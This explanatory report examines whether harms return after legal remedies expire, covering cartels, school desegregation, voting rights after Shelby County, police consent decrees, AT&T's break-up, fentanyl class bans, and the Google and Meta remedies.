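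Forman (2012), in *Racial Critiques of Mass Incarceration*, makes a related criticism of scholars who call the American prison system a new Jim Crow, after the old segregation laws. He credits them with drawing attention to real injustices, but argues that the comparison gives an incomplete account of how mass imprisonment began and overlooks violent crime and Black people's own views on punishment. Old arguments can also serve new ends. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, describes Douglas NeJaime's work on same-sex marriage as the inverse of Siegel's theory. In NeJaime's account, arguments for recognising families outside marriage survived and helped to change marriage itself.

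These criticisms point to a danger in claiming that a harm has returned in new form. If every later injustice can count as the old one transformed, nothing could disprove the claim. Siegel partly guards against this by asking whether the new system distributes benefits between the same groups in much the same way. However, her examples do not involve time limits. Courts gave up the husband's right permanently, so her history supports the claim that harms return in new form but is not evidence about what happens when remedies expire.

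### The company keeps its tools and people

A company can restart the conduct cheaply if it still has what it needs. Knowledge is the hardest thing for a remedy to take away, as Chowdhury and Crede's *Post-Cartel Tacit Collusion* (2020) showed in a laboratory experiment with 228 students.

In each round, three students acted as rival firms and chose a price between 90 and 102. Each sale cost them 90, and a computerised buyer bought only at the lowest price. If all three charged 102, each earned the equivalent of 60 pence. If they competed down to 91, each earned 5 pence. For the first ten rounds, most groups could agree to charge 102 but did not have to keep the agreement. The experimenters then banned agreements without warning.

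Prices stayed high after the ban, whether or not the rules had included fines for collusion. One cause was inertia, because the old price was an obvious one to repeat. The students had also learned whom they could trust, so the most successful cartels were the best at keeping prices high without talking. When the experimenters moved students into groups of strangers, the effect disappeared. Chowdhury and Crede suggest barring price-fixing managers from their posts.

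The stakes were tiny and each version of the experiment had only 12 to 14 groups, so the result is weak evidence about how large companies behave. Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. After investigators exposed a cartel in lysine, an animal-feed additive, prices rose. The firms may have learned to cooperate without communicating. They also had a legal reason to keep prices up. Courts often estimate a cartel's overcharge by comparing its prices with later ones, so high prices after the cartel make the overcharge look smaller and reduce the penalty.

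Companies can also keep using what they learned before a law changed. In 1933 the National Industrial Recovery Act let American companies cooperate on prices and output, and the Supreme Court struck it down two years later. Levenstein and colleagues cite research finding that those two years made it easier to organise cartels, particularly to agree on market shares, and to limit competition after the law had gone. A remedy that leaves a company's staff and systems in place faces much the same problem, and the company has often had more than two years of practice.

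### The monitor leaves

The end date itself makes returning to the conduct more attractive. If a monitor's departure cut the chance of detection from 20% to 5% a year, the value of returning would rise from $40 million to $85 million, even with the same profit and fine. The penalty may also fall, and the FTC will find it harder to win a new case once its order has lapsed.

Knowledge of the company is lost when the monitor leaves. The reports stop, the officials who understood the company move to other work, and a new investigator may not know which figures to ask for.

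How much the end of supervision matters depends on how good the supervision was. Live Nation had no outside monitor for the first decade of its decree, so letting the decree expire on time would have reduced the chance of detection only slightly. Purdue's supervisors missed or tolerated serious misconduct while they were still in place. A good monitor might also leave something useful behind, such as a compliance department that staff trust enough to report to. There seems to be little direct research on what companies do after a monitor leaves, even though prosecutors and agencies have often relied on monitors.

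### Rivals who were never bound

A remedy usually binds one or a few companies while their competitors continue the practice. If customers move to those competitors, a bound company loses money by abstaining. If it loses $5 million a year this way, returning to the practice would bring in $15 million a year instead of $10 million, and would be worth $90 million instead of $40 million.

Rivals can also make a return less attractive. If they have taken so much of the market that the practice would earn the company only $6 million a year, the expected fines cancel the gain. This may be one reason some companies don't resume the practice, even though the harm continues without them.

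The closest evidence comes from Levenstein and colleagues, who distinguished industries where collusion recurs from companies that repeatedly collude. Price-fixing recurs among American petrol stations and concrete suppliers, but often among different firms, many of which operate in only one place. None of the 83 cartel members the European Commission convicted in transport and storage was a repeat offender. Among chemical makers, 9% were, counting firms that continued another cartel after a fine.

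When new firms keep committing the same offence, the cause is probably a feature of the market, such as prices that everyone can see or transport costs that keep distant competitors out. A longer order against one offender would do little about that, even if the offender obeyed it perfectly. But these figures don't show that rivals not bound by a remedy lead a reformed company to reoffend. Researchers could test that by comparing companies leaving similar remedies, some in markets where the remedy had bound every competitor and some where it had bound only one.

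## How often does the harm return, and does the end date cause it?

Failures get more news coverage than successes, so a collection of famous cases such as Purdue's and Boeing's exaggerates how often remedies fail. Suppose 100 companies leave supervision, ten relapse, and journalists write about eight of those ten and two of the other 90. Someone relying on those articles would conclude that 80% of companies relapse, when the true rate is 10%.

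Nobody seems to have counted how many supervised organisations relapse after their terms end. Economists and political scientists have instead measured the average change after supervision stops, mostly in American school districts, elections, police forces and federal contractors. We can't tell from an average whether every place got a little worse or a few got much worse, but it can help show whether ending supervision caused the change.

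The effect of ending supervision is hard to establish because organisations that leave supervision differ from those that stay. Under the Supreme Court's test from the Oklahoma City case, a judge should release the school districts that seem least likely to discriminate again, which makes release look safer than it would be for the others. But the school boards that ask for release may be the ones keen to stop busing, which would make release look more dangerous.

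Harms can also grow for reasons unrelated to the end of a remedy. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for voting rights, found that the gap between white and Black turnout grew almost everywhere in the United States in the decade after 2013. So the gap would probably have grown in the places that left federal supervision that year even if the supervision had continued.

### How a comparison group helps

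Researchers can remove a national trend by subtracting the change in similar places that the release did not affect:

effect of release = change in released places − change in comparison places

Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, school segregation rises from 30 to 36 in districts that courts release from desegregation orders and from 30 to 32 in districts still under orders. Release explains only four of the six points, because segregation also rises by two points in the districts still under orders. Economists call this comparison difference-in-differences.

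An event study makes the same comparison separately for each year before and after release. Districts leave their orders at different times, so researchers line them up by years since release. If segregation was already rising faster in the released districts before their orders ended, something other than release was probably contributing. The method still assumes that, without release, segregation would have kept changing at the same pace in both groups. Researchers cannot test this directly because they cannot observe what the released districts would have done under continued orders.

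### Schools released from desegregation orders

The Oklahoma City ruling was the first of three in the early 1990s that made it easier for school districts to leave their desegregation orders. Of the 480 districts with at least 2,000 pupils that were under an order in 1991, 214 had left by 2010, according to Chalkbeat's *When school districts resegregate, more black and Hispanic students drop out*.

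In *The End of Court-Ordered Desegregation* (2011), Lutz used an event study of these releases and found that they caused a moderate increase in racial segregation. In an earlier version, *Post Brown vs. the Board of Education* (2005), Lutz described the increase as gradual.

*Brown Fades* (Sean Reardon and colleagues, 2012) compared released districts with those still under orders and also found that segregation rose gradually after release. It rose most in the South, in elementary schools, and in districts that had been least segregated beforehand. The least segregated districts had the most integration to lose, so their larger increase fits the idea that the orders had been holding segregation down. The result for elementary schools matches Oklahoma City's 1985 plan for its youngest pupils.

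The effects on pupils are less clear. Lutz found that more Black pupils outside the South dropped out or moved to private schools after release, with no change in the South. David Liebowitz, whose study Chalkbeat reported, found that dropout rates among Black and Hispanic pupils rose immediately after release and stayed higher.

The effects on pupils don't closely match the rise in segregation. Segregation rose most in the South, where Lutz found no effect on Black pupils' attendance, and it rose gradually, while Liebowitz found an immediate effect on dropping out. Pupils may have lost more than integrated schools when the orders ended, since some orders also required extra spending on schools that served mostly Black pupils.

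Lutz also found evidence that white pupils came back to released districts. This somewhat supports the old argument that busing drives white families away. It also means that a district's schools can become more segregated while the district as a whole becomes more racially mixed.

The boards that most wanted to end busing may have asked for release first, so these studies may overstate what would happen in districts still under orders. Even so, they are the strongest evidence that ending supervision can itself bring back a harm, at least if we count one-race schools as the harm, as Justice Marshall did.

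### Voting rules after *Shelby County*

From 1965, Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act required states and counties with a history of racial discrimination to get federal approval, known as preclearance, before changing any election rule. They had to satisfy the Justice Department, or a federal court in Washington, that the change had no racially discriminatory purpose or effect. A formula in Section 4 determined which places were covered. It originally applied to those that had used literacy tests or similar devices and where fewer than half of adults had registered or voted by November 1964.

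Outright refusals were rare. *Throwing Away the Umbrella* (Komisarchik and White, 2025) reports that the department objected to about 2,300 of 400,000 proposed changes between 1982 and 2005, and asked for more information in almost 14,000 cases. Having to seek approval probably discouraged officials from proposing other changes.

Congress renewed the Voting Rights Act's preclearance system in 2006 for another 25 years, but the Supreme Court ended it early. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), it struck down the formula that determined which places were covered, by five votes to four. The Alabama county that brought the case had argued that literacy tests were long gone and that Black and white voters in the South had registered and voted at similar rates since the 1980s. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, compared the decision to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you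 aren't getting wet. Congress could still write a new formula, but it hasn't.

The ruling released about 900 counties on the same day, whether or not they had asked, so researchers don't have to worry about which places judges chose to release. But because the counties were all released at once, anything else that affected them differently from other counties after 2013 will look like an effect of the ruling.

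Within 24 hours, Texas's attorney general announced that a suspended voter identification law would take effect. North Carolina soon passed a law that required photo identification, cut early voting and ended same-day registration. A federal appeals court struck it down in 2016 for targeting Black voters with "almost surgical precision", but the case took three years.

Komisarchik and White found that the share of states with a photo identification law rose by 44 percentage points more among formerly covered states than among others. Formerly covered counties also seem to have removed an additional 2.3% or so of registered voters from the electoral rolls, though this difference could be due to chance. There was no sign that these counties cut the number of poll workers.

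Release may also have changed how officials treated voters. In 2012 researchers tested how local election officials responded to voters' questions and found ethnic discrimination across the country, except in covered places. In a similar test after the ruling, the formerly covered places no longer differed from the rest of the country. Preclearance didn't govern how officials answered questions, but the federal attention that came with it had probably been restraining them anyway.

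### Did fewer Black people vote?

Researchers disagree about whether these changes reduced Black turnout. The two main studies are Komisarchik and White's and *Disparate Racial Impacts of Shelby County v. Holder on Voter Turnout* (Billings, Braun and colleagues, 2023).

| Study | Elections | Places compared | Effect on Black turnout relative to white turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komisarchik and White | 2008–2020 | Formerly covered counties and the rest of the country | 0.7 points lower, but could be zero |
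| Billings and colleagues | 2006–2018 | Neighbourhoods with more and fewer Black residents, in covered states and adjacent ones | 0.8 to 1.0 points lower |
| Brennan Center | 2008–2022 | Formerly covered places and the rest of the country | About 5 points lower by 2022 |

Part of the disagreement is about how to average counties. Suppose the turnout gap widens by five points in each of nine small counties with 1,000 Black citizens and doesn't change in one city with 91,000. The gap has then widened by 4.5 points in the average county, but by only 0.45 points for the average Black citizen.

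Komisarchik and White give more weight to counties with more Black residents. Kevin Morris of the Brennan Center and Michael Miller, whose 2024 paper found that the ruling significantly widened the gap, mostly weight counties equally. Komisarchik and White say this is the main reason the results differ, and Morris and Miller get estimates similar to theirs when they use a similar calculation.

Komisarchik and White have the better argument, because the concern is about voters and estimates of voters' race are least reliable in counties with few Black residents. But weighting isn't the whole explanation, since Billings and colleagues found roughly the same fall whether or not they weighted by population.

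Komisarchik and White's result is also weaker evidence of no effect than it first appears, because the margin of error around their main estimate runs from a gap about 2.3 points wider to one about 0.9 points narrower. This range easily includes the fall of about one point that Billings and colleagues found.

Billings and colleagues could detect smaller effects because they compared census blocks, the smallest census areas, within the same county and election. They compared blocks that were more than 11% Black with blocks that had no Black residents. This helps to detect changes that affect particular neighbourhoods, such as the closure of a polling station, but it can't detect a fall in turnout that affects everyone in a county equally. The drop was 30% to 60% larger in counties with above-average Black and Hispanic populations, where suppressing votes would affect results most. The evidence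 on Hispanic turnout was weaker.

Billings and colleagues used a list of registered voters from late 2020, which leaves out people whom officials had removed from the rolls and who had not registered again. They also measured turnout as a share of registered voters, whereas Komisarchik and White measured it as a share of all citizens of voting age. Billings and colleagues could therefore have missed some of the harm if purges stopped people from voting.

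The choice of years also affects the result. *Voter Suppression Laws and the Racial Turnout Gap in America* (Clayton and Todd, 2025) uses survey data from the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. Black turnout was unusually high in 2012, when Barack Obama was running for re-election, so a comparison that starts there will tend to show a decline even in places that the ruling didn't affect. Komisarchik and White avoid surveys because people overstate how often they vote.

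The studies' different end dates may explain more of the difference between their estimates. The fall that Billings and colleagues measured grew with each election up to 2018. Komisarchik and White saw the gap narrow everywhere in 2020, but less in formerly covered places. They are reluctant to read much into a single election held during a pandemic. The Brennan Center's estimate, the largest of the three, includes 2022.

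Black turnout therefore probably fell slightly relative to white turnout, by about a percentage point in the first few elections, and may have fallen further since. A drop of that size could decide a close election, but it is small compared with the harm that the Voting Rights Act originally addressed. Just before the Act, only 7% of voting-age Black citizens in Mississippi were registered.

Komisarchik and White argue that modern restrictions keep fewer people away than literacy tests did. One study they cite found that at most 0.31% of voters in Michigan and Florida had voted without identification. Permanent parts of the Act also stayed in force after 2013. Plaintiffs used Section 2, which bans discriminatory voting rules everywhere, to defeat North Carolina's law. The studies therefore measure what happened when one protection ended and another remained. In April 2026 the Supreme Court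 also weakened Section 2, in a case about Louisiana's congressional districts, so the results up to 2022 may not predict the next few elections well.

### Police forces after federal supervision

The evidence on police forces is thinner. A 1994 law lets the Justice Department sue a force that has a pattern of misconduct, and the decrees the department abandoned in 2025 came from this law. *Examining the Sustainability of Pattern or Practice Police Misconduct Reform* (Chanin, 2015) followed Pittsburgh, Washington and Cincinnati, which had all completed the process. It used records of public complaints, officers' use of force and lawsuits, as well as interviews with people involved.

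The criminologist Samuel Walker, reviewing the federal programme, concludes that evaluations have generally found that decrees achieve significant reforms. He cites two studies, one of them Chanin's, that found some of the reforms eroding in certain departments.

Three cities without a comparison group can't show that the end of supervision caused the erosion, because crime, budgets and police chiefs change too. A rise in complaints is also hard to interpret, since it may mean that officers are behaving worse or that residents trust the complaints system more. Officers usually report their own use of force, so if they file fewer reports once the monitor has left, the figures can improve even if policing gets worse.

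### Gains that lasted

Employment offers the best evidence that a temporary remedy can have lasting effects. A 1965 executive order required federal contractors above a certain size to try to hire qualified minority workers where such workers were underrepresented. According to the American Economic Association (2017), contractors had to write a plan and track their progress, and could lose the contract if they fell behind.

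A company came under the rule when it won a contract and could leave its coverage when it no longer held one. *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller 2017) used these changes in an event study of individual workplaces. In the five years after a workplace first came under the rule, the Black share of its employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share kept rising at a similar pace after the rule stopped applying.

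Miller's explanation is that the rule led employers to get better at choosing staff. An employer that finds it hard to judge Black applicants may overlook good ones. Once it has invested in better ways of assessing people, it has a business reason to keep hiring those it would have missed, even without the rule. Large employers use more methods to screen applicants and have a higher Black share of workers, which fits this account. But Kody Carmody, summarising the study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, notes that Miller's data could not rule out other explanations. For example, a company that hoped to win another contract may have kept its plan.

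The effect may also be specific to the period Miller studied. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, a 2022 Census Bureau working paper, applied Miller's approach to data from 2000 to 2014 and found that winning a contract had no effect on hiring or employment shares for any minority group. The rule may have changed employers' habits early on and had little further effect, or enforcement may have weakened. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If the later study is right, the repeal may have little immediate effect on Black employment.

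Police hiring gives a similar result, with an important qualification. From the 1970s, discrimination lawsuits forced many American police departments to follow hiring plans, often with quotas. *Does Temporary Affirmative Action Produce Persistent Effects?* (Miller and Segal, 2008) examined 140 of these lawsuits using 33 years of confidential data on 479 large state and local agencies. (This is Amalia Miller, not Conrad Miller.) The plans raised Black employment by 4.5 to 6.2 percentage points relative to national trends, with gains at every rank.

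In the published version, Miller and Segal (2012) found that these gains did not erode in the fifteen years after the plans ended. However, Black employment grew significantly more slowly in those departments than in departments whose plans continued.

The lack of erosion is only partly reassuring, because police officers tend to stay in the job for decades. Someone who joined at 25 in the last year of a plan would normally still be serving fifteen years later. The Black share of a force could therefore hold steady for a long time even if its new recruits were as white as they had been before the plan. The slower growth suggests that some forces did recruit fewer Black officers after their plans ended. But some forces may have ended their plans because they had reached their targets, in which case we would expect slower growth.

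### Partial and slow return

In the voting and school cases, public bodies quickly changed what they directly controlled, and the harm followed slowly. States passed photo identification laws within a year of *Shelby County*, but the effect on turnout grew over several elections. Chalkbeat reports that school officials often quickly dismantled the systems that had kept schools integrated, yet segregation rose only gradually. An observer who checked soon after oversight ended might have concluded that ending it had done no harm.

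Ending supervision probably caused some of the harm to return in schools, and a smaller amount in voting. The police evidence doesn't show whether it had the same effect there. In employment, the gains lasted after the rules ended, though progress in police forces slowed. None of the studies found that conditions returned fully to what they were before the remedy.

These averages may not apply to companies such as Purdue and Live Nation. A school board doesn't earn money from segregation, and a contractor that had learned to hire better had no reason to stop. Companies that could return to a profitable practice might relapse more often. The low relapse rate among firms that the European Commission fined for joining cartels suggests otherwise, but that figure has no comparison group.

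## What did the remedies that lasted have in common?

The remedies that held up best had someone with the right and the motive to enforce them, and courts or legislatures usually had to revise them along the way. No single feature was enough to keep a remedy working. Harms often return in part once supervision ends, but averages don't show why some remedies hold up better than others. Some of the difference probably comes from design choices, such as whether a remedy expires, whether it changes what a company owns, how broadly it defines the harm and whether it binds competitors. Only a few cases test any of these choices, and two of the most ambitious, involving Google and Meta, have barely begun.

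### No end date

The Memphis police once had a Domestic Intelligence Unit that watched political activists. Chan Kendrick and several others sued in 1976, and two years later the city signed a consent decree, with no end date, that barred the police from gathering "political intelligence".

In 2017 activists sued again after discovering that they were on the city's "escort list" of politically active people entering City Hall, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee's *Opinion and Order* (2020). The next year Judge Jon McCalla found that the police had broken the 1978 decree, partly by monitoring protesters' social media accounts (Associated Press (2018)). He held the city in contempt and ordered an independent monitor. The decree covered social media, which did not exist in 1978, because it banned collecting information about people's politics by any method.

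The decree had no end date, but the police still surveilled activists. The judge found that the city had failed to train its officers on what the decree prohibited, which led to a "shared misunderstanding" and many violations, according to the ACLU of Tennessee (2020). Because the decree was still in force, those violations could be punished. Without it, the activists would have had to prove that the police had violated the Constitution, and the Supreme Court had ruled in 1972 that people can't sue merely because government surveillance discourages them from speaking.

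Even with the decree, the case nearly failed over who could enforce it. The city challenged the individual activists' right to do so. The ACLU of Tennessee, which had brought the 1970s lawsuit, then joined the case and had to prove its own right at trial. A permanent decree therefore does little unless someone can still enforce it decades later.

Chicago's police had a similar unit, known as the Red Squad, and a similar consent decree, which a court approved in 1982. The city later argued that the decree was outdated because police culture and the threat from politically motivated criminals had changed. A magistrate judge who reviewed the evidence disagreed, finding nothing in the decree that would hinder legitimate police work, according to the ACLU's *Chicago Judge Rejects Return to Days of "Red Squad"*. But the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, sided with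 the city in *Alliance to End Repression v. City of Chicago* (2001). It kept the core ban on investigations meant to deter free expression and removed most of the detailed restrictions on investigating politically motivated crime.

In the autumn of 2002, while police were preparing for an international business conference, at least one undercover officer attended a meeting of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker group. The city disclosed this in 2004, in an audit that the decree required it to file publicly, according to the ACLU of Illinois. In 2009 the city and the ACLU jointly asked the judge to dissolve the decree, and she did. The Quaker group sued over the 2002 investigation, and the city later agreed to pay $12,500. Both sides said the police had found no wrongdoing by the Quakers (CBS News).

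It is harder to say what Chicago's police have done since. They have needed only "a legitimate law enforcement purpose" to investigate political groups, a standard that the ACLU of Illinois calls too low and too vague. Before a NATO summit in 2012, undercover officers mixed with protesters, and prosecutors brought terrorism charges against three activists the officers had met. A jury acquitted the three of terrorism in 2014 but convicted them of possessing firebombs. The police can reasonably say they found a crime, so the case does not show a return to the Red Squad. But the public learned of the 2002 investigation through an audit that the city no longer has to publish, so the lack of later scandals is weak evidence that the police stopped such investigations.

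Police in Memphis and Chicago both watched political groups while a decree was in force, and people in both cities went to court. In Memphis, the judge appointed a monitor and the decree stayed in force. By the time the Quakers' lawsuit in Chicago ended in a small payment, the decree there was no longer in force. The ACLU has since urged Chicago's City Council to pass stricter rules.

Chicago's complaint about outdated rules is the main objection to permanent remedies, and it is stronger for companies than for police forces. Companies under old orders compete with companies that are not, sometimes while following rules as dated as AOL's duty to use first-class mail. Enforcement costs also continue. In Memphis, the Kendrick Consent Decree Monitoring Team had at least seven members, including specialists in auditing, free speech, police practices and social media. There seems to be little systematic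 evidence on what old orders cost companies, so nobody can say how often the burden outweighs the benefit.

Still, an outdated rule can be revised without ending the remedy. In 2020 McCalla modified the Memphis decree to cover social media, after public comments and long negotiations between the city and the ACLU. A sensible compromise is to keep a short core prohibition indefinitely and review the detailed duties every few years. A company would then have to show why a rule should go, much as countries that want to end the international moratorium on commercial whaling need a three-quarters majority. Bans on deceiving customers would suit this approach.

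### Structural change

The US government used both permanent conduct rules and a break-up against AT&T. For most of the 20th century, AT&T owned most of the country's local telephone companies, the main long-distance network and the factories that made its equipment. A 1956 consent decree largely confined it to the regulated telephone business and made it license its patents, but did not break it up.

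In 1974 the Justice Department sued AT&T again. MCI and other new long-distance companies needed AT&T's local wires to reach their customers, and AT&T, which competed with them, had a strong incentive to make this difficult. Under a 1982 settlement, AT&T gave up its local telephone business, which became seven independent regional companies on 1 January 1984. These companies had no long-distance business to protect, so they had little reason to favour AT&T over MCI. A rule against discrimination would have left AT&T with the same incentive to obstruct its competitors.

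The break-up seems to have achieved its main aim of weakening AT&T's hold on long-distance service. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to roughly half in 1996. Rules requiring local companies to give all long-distance carriers equally good connections also contributed, and regulators were changing telephone prices over the same period.

The breakup of AT&T still required supervision. To stop the regional companies from repeating AT&T's behaviour, the decree kept them out of long-distance service, equipment manufacturing and, at first, information services. Judge Harold Greene spent more than a decade ruling on requests for exceptions. In 1996 Congress replaced the decree with a law that let the regional companies sell long-distance service in their home areas once they had opened their local networks to competitors.

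The companies then began to merge. SBC, originally the regional company for Texas and its neighbours, bought the regional companies for California and the Midwest. In 2005 it bought AT&T and took the AT&T name, and the next year it bought the regional company for the Southeast. The regional companies for the Northeast and mid-Atlantic merged in 1997 and later became Verizon. By the end of 2006, six of the original seven belonged to two companies.

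The original harm mostly did not come back, although this looks like a return in new form. Long distance had almost stopped being a separate business by then, and customers could also make calls through mobile networks and cable companies. The mergers did create two very large companies, which raises different worries about competition. They also happened in public, because SBC had to ask the Justice Department and the telecommunications regulator before buying each company. A company leaving a conduct remedy can usually resume its old practice without telling anyone.

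The main drawback of structural remedies is that they are hard to obtain. In 2025 a judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser or to order a possible later sale of its Android operating system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). To justify a break-up, the government generally needs stronger proof that the illegal conduct created or preserved the monopoly. A sale can also destroy the benefits of running the businesses together, and it is much harder to reverse than a mistaken rule.

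### Banning a class

The United States used to ban new variants of fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid, one at a time. Chemists could make a small change to the molecule and sell a drug that was not yet banned. The DEA typically needed more than a year to issue a temporary ban on each one. Prosecutors could use a law on drugs similar to banned ones, but they had to convince each jury that the chemical structure and effects were close enough.

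In February 2018 the DEA temporarily banned a whole class of fentanyl-related substances, defined by five kinds of change to fentanyl's structure. The class contains thousands of chemicals, most of them untested. Congress extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025).

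The ban's supporters point to a steep fall in police seizures and other encounters, but most of the fall in laboratory reports comes from a change in which variants were counted. *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, counts 7,058 laboratory reports in 2016 and 2017 of fentanyl variants that the DEA had not banned by name, and 787 in the next two years, a drop of 89%. Shortly before the class ban, the DEA had banned 11 variants by name, which removed them from the count. Those variants produced another 5,065 reports in 2018 and 2019. Including them brings the total to 5,852, a drop of only 17%. Reports of all fentanyl variants and related compounds, including those already banned by name, rose from 28,464 to 43,967 between the two periods.

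The better evidence is the drop in new drugs. The DEA identified 26 new variants in the 25 months before the ban and 12 in the 30 months after it, so the rate fell by more than half. The later variants were also much rarer on the street. We would expect this if the ban removed the reward for redesigning the molecule. But GAO did not try to establish the cause, and China, a major source of these drugs, imposed its own class ban in May 2019.

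Opioids outside the class soon became a problem. Nitazenes, another family of synthetic opioids that a Swiss company first made in the 1950s, emerged on the recreational drug market in 2019, according to the Federal Register (2026). Many are more potent than fentanyl. *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)*, a study of deaths in the Australian state of Victoria, reports that researchers have linked the rise of such drugs to the American and Chinese class bans. The timing is consistent with this, though traffickers might have turned to nitazenes anyway.

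The Drug Enforcement Administration has banned nitazenes individually by name, as it once did with fentanyl variants. It had banned 12 by late 2024, and in October 2025 its *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2025) temporarily banned seven more. That order expires in October 2027.

A broader definition might have prevented this. A 2019 bill would have banned drugs by how they act on the brain's main opioid receptor. It would have covered nitazenes, but also morphine, which hospitals use every day, so such a law would need exceptions for medicines.

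The class ban already has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because some of the chemicals it covers may be harmless or medically useful. A drug can resemble an opioid and still save lives, as naloxone does by reversing overdoses. Scientists need special approval to study banned substances, and the median wait for fentanyl-related ones was 56 days after a complete application. The 2025 law made research easier but did not create a fast way to remove a harmless drug from the class. Defence lawyers also worry about long sentences for trace amounts. A class ban works best when most drugs in the class are harmful, or when officials can quickly exempt those that are not.

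### Covering the next technology

Google's search case began as a dispute about web browsers and phones. In August 2024 a judge found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple, phone makers and wireless carriers to make it the default search engine. Those payments reached $26.3 billion in 2021. AI chatbots hardly featured in the 2023 trial, but at the 2025 hearing on remedies, witnesses described them as a serious threat to Google's search business.

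The judge, Amit Mehta, therefore extended the remedy to AI, which had played no part in the original violation. He worried that Google could use the same "anticompetitive playbook" for AI products. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) bars Google from requiring phone makers to install its Gemini chatbot to get access to its app store, and from paying companies to keep rival AI products off their devices. It also limits any paid agreement to distribute Google's search or AI products to one year, so competitors get regular chances to bid.

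Google must also share some search data with qualified competitors and supply them with search results for up to five years. AI companies can qualify if they plan to compete in search or search advertising.

The judgment defines an AI product as any generative AI service one of whose main functions is answering questions "across a wide variety of topics" using a broad range of public information. Because the definition is based on what a product does, renaming Gemini would not free Google from the terms. An AI agent that mainly books travel or shops might fall outside the definition, though many such agents also answer general questions.

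The judge refused to add a general ban on getting around the terms because he considered it too vague for a court order (extracts in Picker 2025, *Antitrust*). The FTC often uses such catch-all clauses in its own orders, but here the government will have to rely on the definitions.

Another way to deal with unforeseen changes is to require approval for each one, as Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act did for election rules. That would be impractical for a search engine, which engineers change constantly. The Google judgment instead sets up a five-person technical committee to help enforce the terms and requires Google to report certain changes to its advertising auctions.

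The judgment took effect in February 2026 and will expire in February 2032 unless the court extends it or the parties agree that it is no longer needed. Its expiry terms are stronger than usual. For four years after it expires, the government or the states can bring evidence that Google broke the rules while they applied and ask the judge to impose at least four more years of compliance. Boeing's prosecutors, by comparison, had six months to act on late discoveries. The longer window makes it riskier for Google to cheat near the end, but Google can still return to exclusive deals after the judgment expires if they are otherwise legal.

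Google also still has a reason to buy default positions, because the judge let it keep paying for them. He feared that a complete ban on payments would hurt the companies that receive them and might raise phone prices or reduce quality. He acknowledged that Google could still outbid its rivals, and said he was prepared to reconsider if competition did not recover.

Both sides have appealed. The U.S. Department of Justice argues in its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed on 21 October, that the judge should have decided whether the remedy could work without a payment ban before considering harm to Google's partners. Google objects to the data-sharing duties and to letting AI companies benefit from them, because AI was not part of the markets it monopolised. The department replies that the appeals court allowed a similar extension in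 the Microsoft case, and that Google itself proposed applying the limits on exclusive contracts to AI.

If the judge had confined the remedy to conventional search engines, Google could have bought default positions for Gemini on the old exclusive terms. Google has a fair point that a court can't know which new products will matter, and that a wrong guess could restrict a business that has done no harm, but by 2025 the judge was no longer guessing about chatbots. Google is also appealing the finding that it broke the law, and the whole remedy could fall if that finding is overturned. As of 21 October, the appeals court had not scheduled oral argument.

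### Terms that tighten if rivals are bound

A company that accepts strict rules may lose customers to competitors that don't. To reduce this risk, Meta's settlement over teenagers' use of Instagram and Facebook links some of its terms to what competitors do.

Meta reached the deal in August 2026 with 52 attorneys general of states, territories and the District of Columbia, without admitting wrongdoing. Users under 18 now have a default limit of two hours a day across both apps, and they need a parent's permission to turn it off. They also cannot use most features between midnight and 6 a.m. Most terms must stay in place for ten years, according to Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026).

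Meta will pay roughly $12 billion to $13 billion regardless of what its competitors do. Another $5.3 billion or so depends on them. By Meta's account, YouTube and TikTok would each have to adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and pay a matching amount. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) also lists Snap among the competitors, and reports that if these companies accept equivalent obligations, Meta must lengthen its own night-time block and tighten its daily limit.

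The arrangement gives the states a strong incentive to pursue the other companies, since each successful case would bring money from two defendants. Meta would pay more if its competitors were bound, but $5.3 billion over ten years is $530 million a year, less than half a percent of its 2021 revenue. Stopping teenagers from moving to TikTok when they reach their limit would probably be worth that much to Meta, and the company has publicly urged its competitors to join. TikTok and YouTube have little reason to volunteer, since they would lose money and young users.

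Teenagers get the weaker version of the rules until Meta's competitors are bound. The terms name only today's competitors, so a new app could attract teenagers, much as Puff Bar replaced Juul. If the limits lapse after ten years, Meta will have the same reason to compete for teenagers' time as it has now.

Enforcement could be a weakness too. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data and staff. Meta must produce a plan to correct any serious weakness, but the auditor's recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Outsiders would then struggle to tell whether the limits work, and would lose the kind of public record that exposed Chicago's surveillance in 2004.

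The table compares the five features. The Google and Meta terms don't yet have a record of results.

| Feature | Reason for return that it counters | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No end date | The organisation can wait for the remedy to expire | A judge punished Memphis in 2018 under a 1978 decree, but police had broken it for lack of training | Rules become outdated, and someone must pay for monitoring and be able to sue decades later |
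| Structural change | The incentive to misbehave survives the remedy | AT&T lost its hold on long distance, though most of its former parts later merged | It requires strong proof, can destroy the benefits of a combined business and is hard to reverse |
| Ban on a class | Small design changes escape a list | New fentanyl variants appeared less than half as often, but nitazenes spread | It can catch harmless or useful things, slow research and lead to excessive punishment |
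| Coverage of successor technology | The same conduct moves to a new product | Google's limits on exclusive deals reach AI chatbots; appeals continue | It can restrict products that have done no harm, and depends on predicting the next technology |
| Terms that tighten if rivals are bound | Competitors gain by continuing the practice | Meta has promised stricter limits and more money if its rivals are bound | Protection stays weaker until rivals are bound, and new competitors may escape |

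## Have technology companies kept their promises to stop or limit AI uses?

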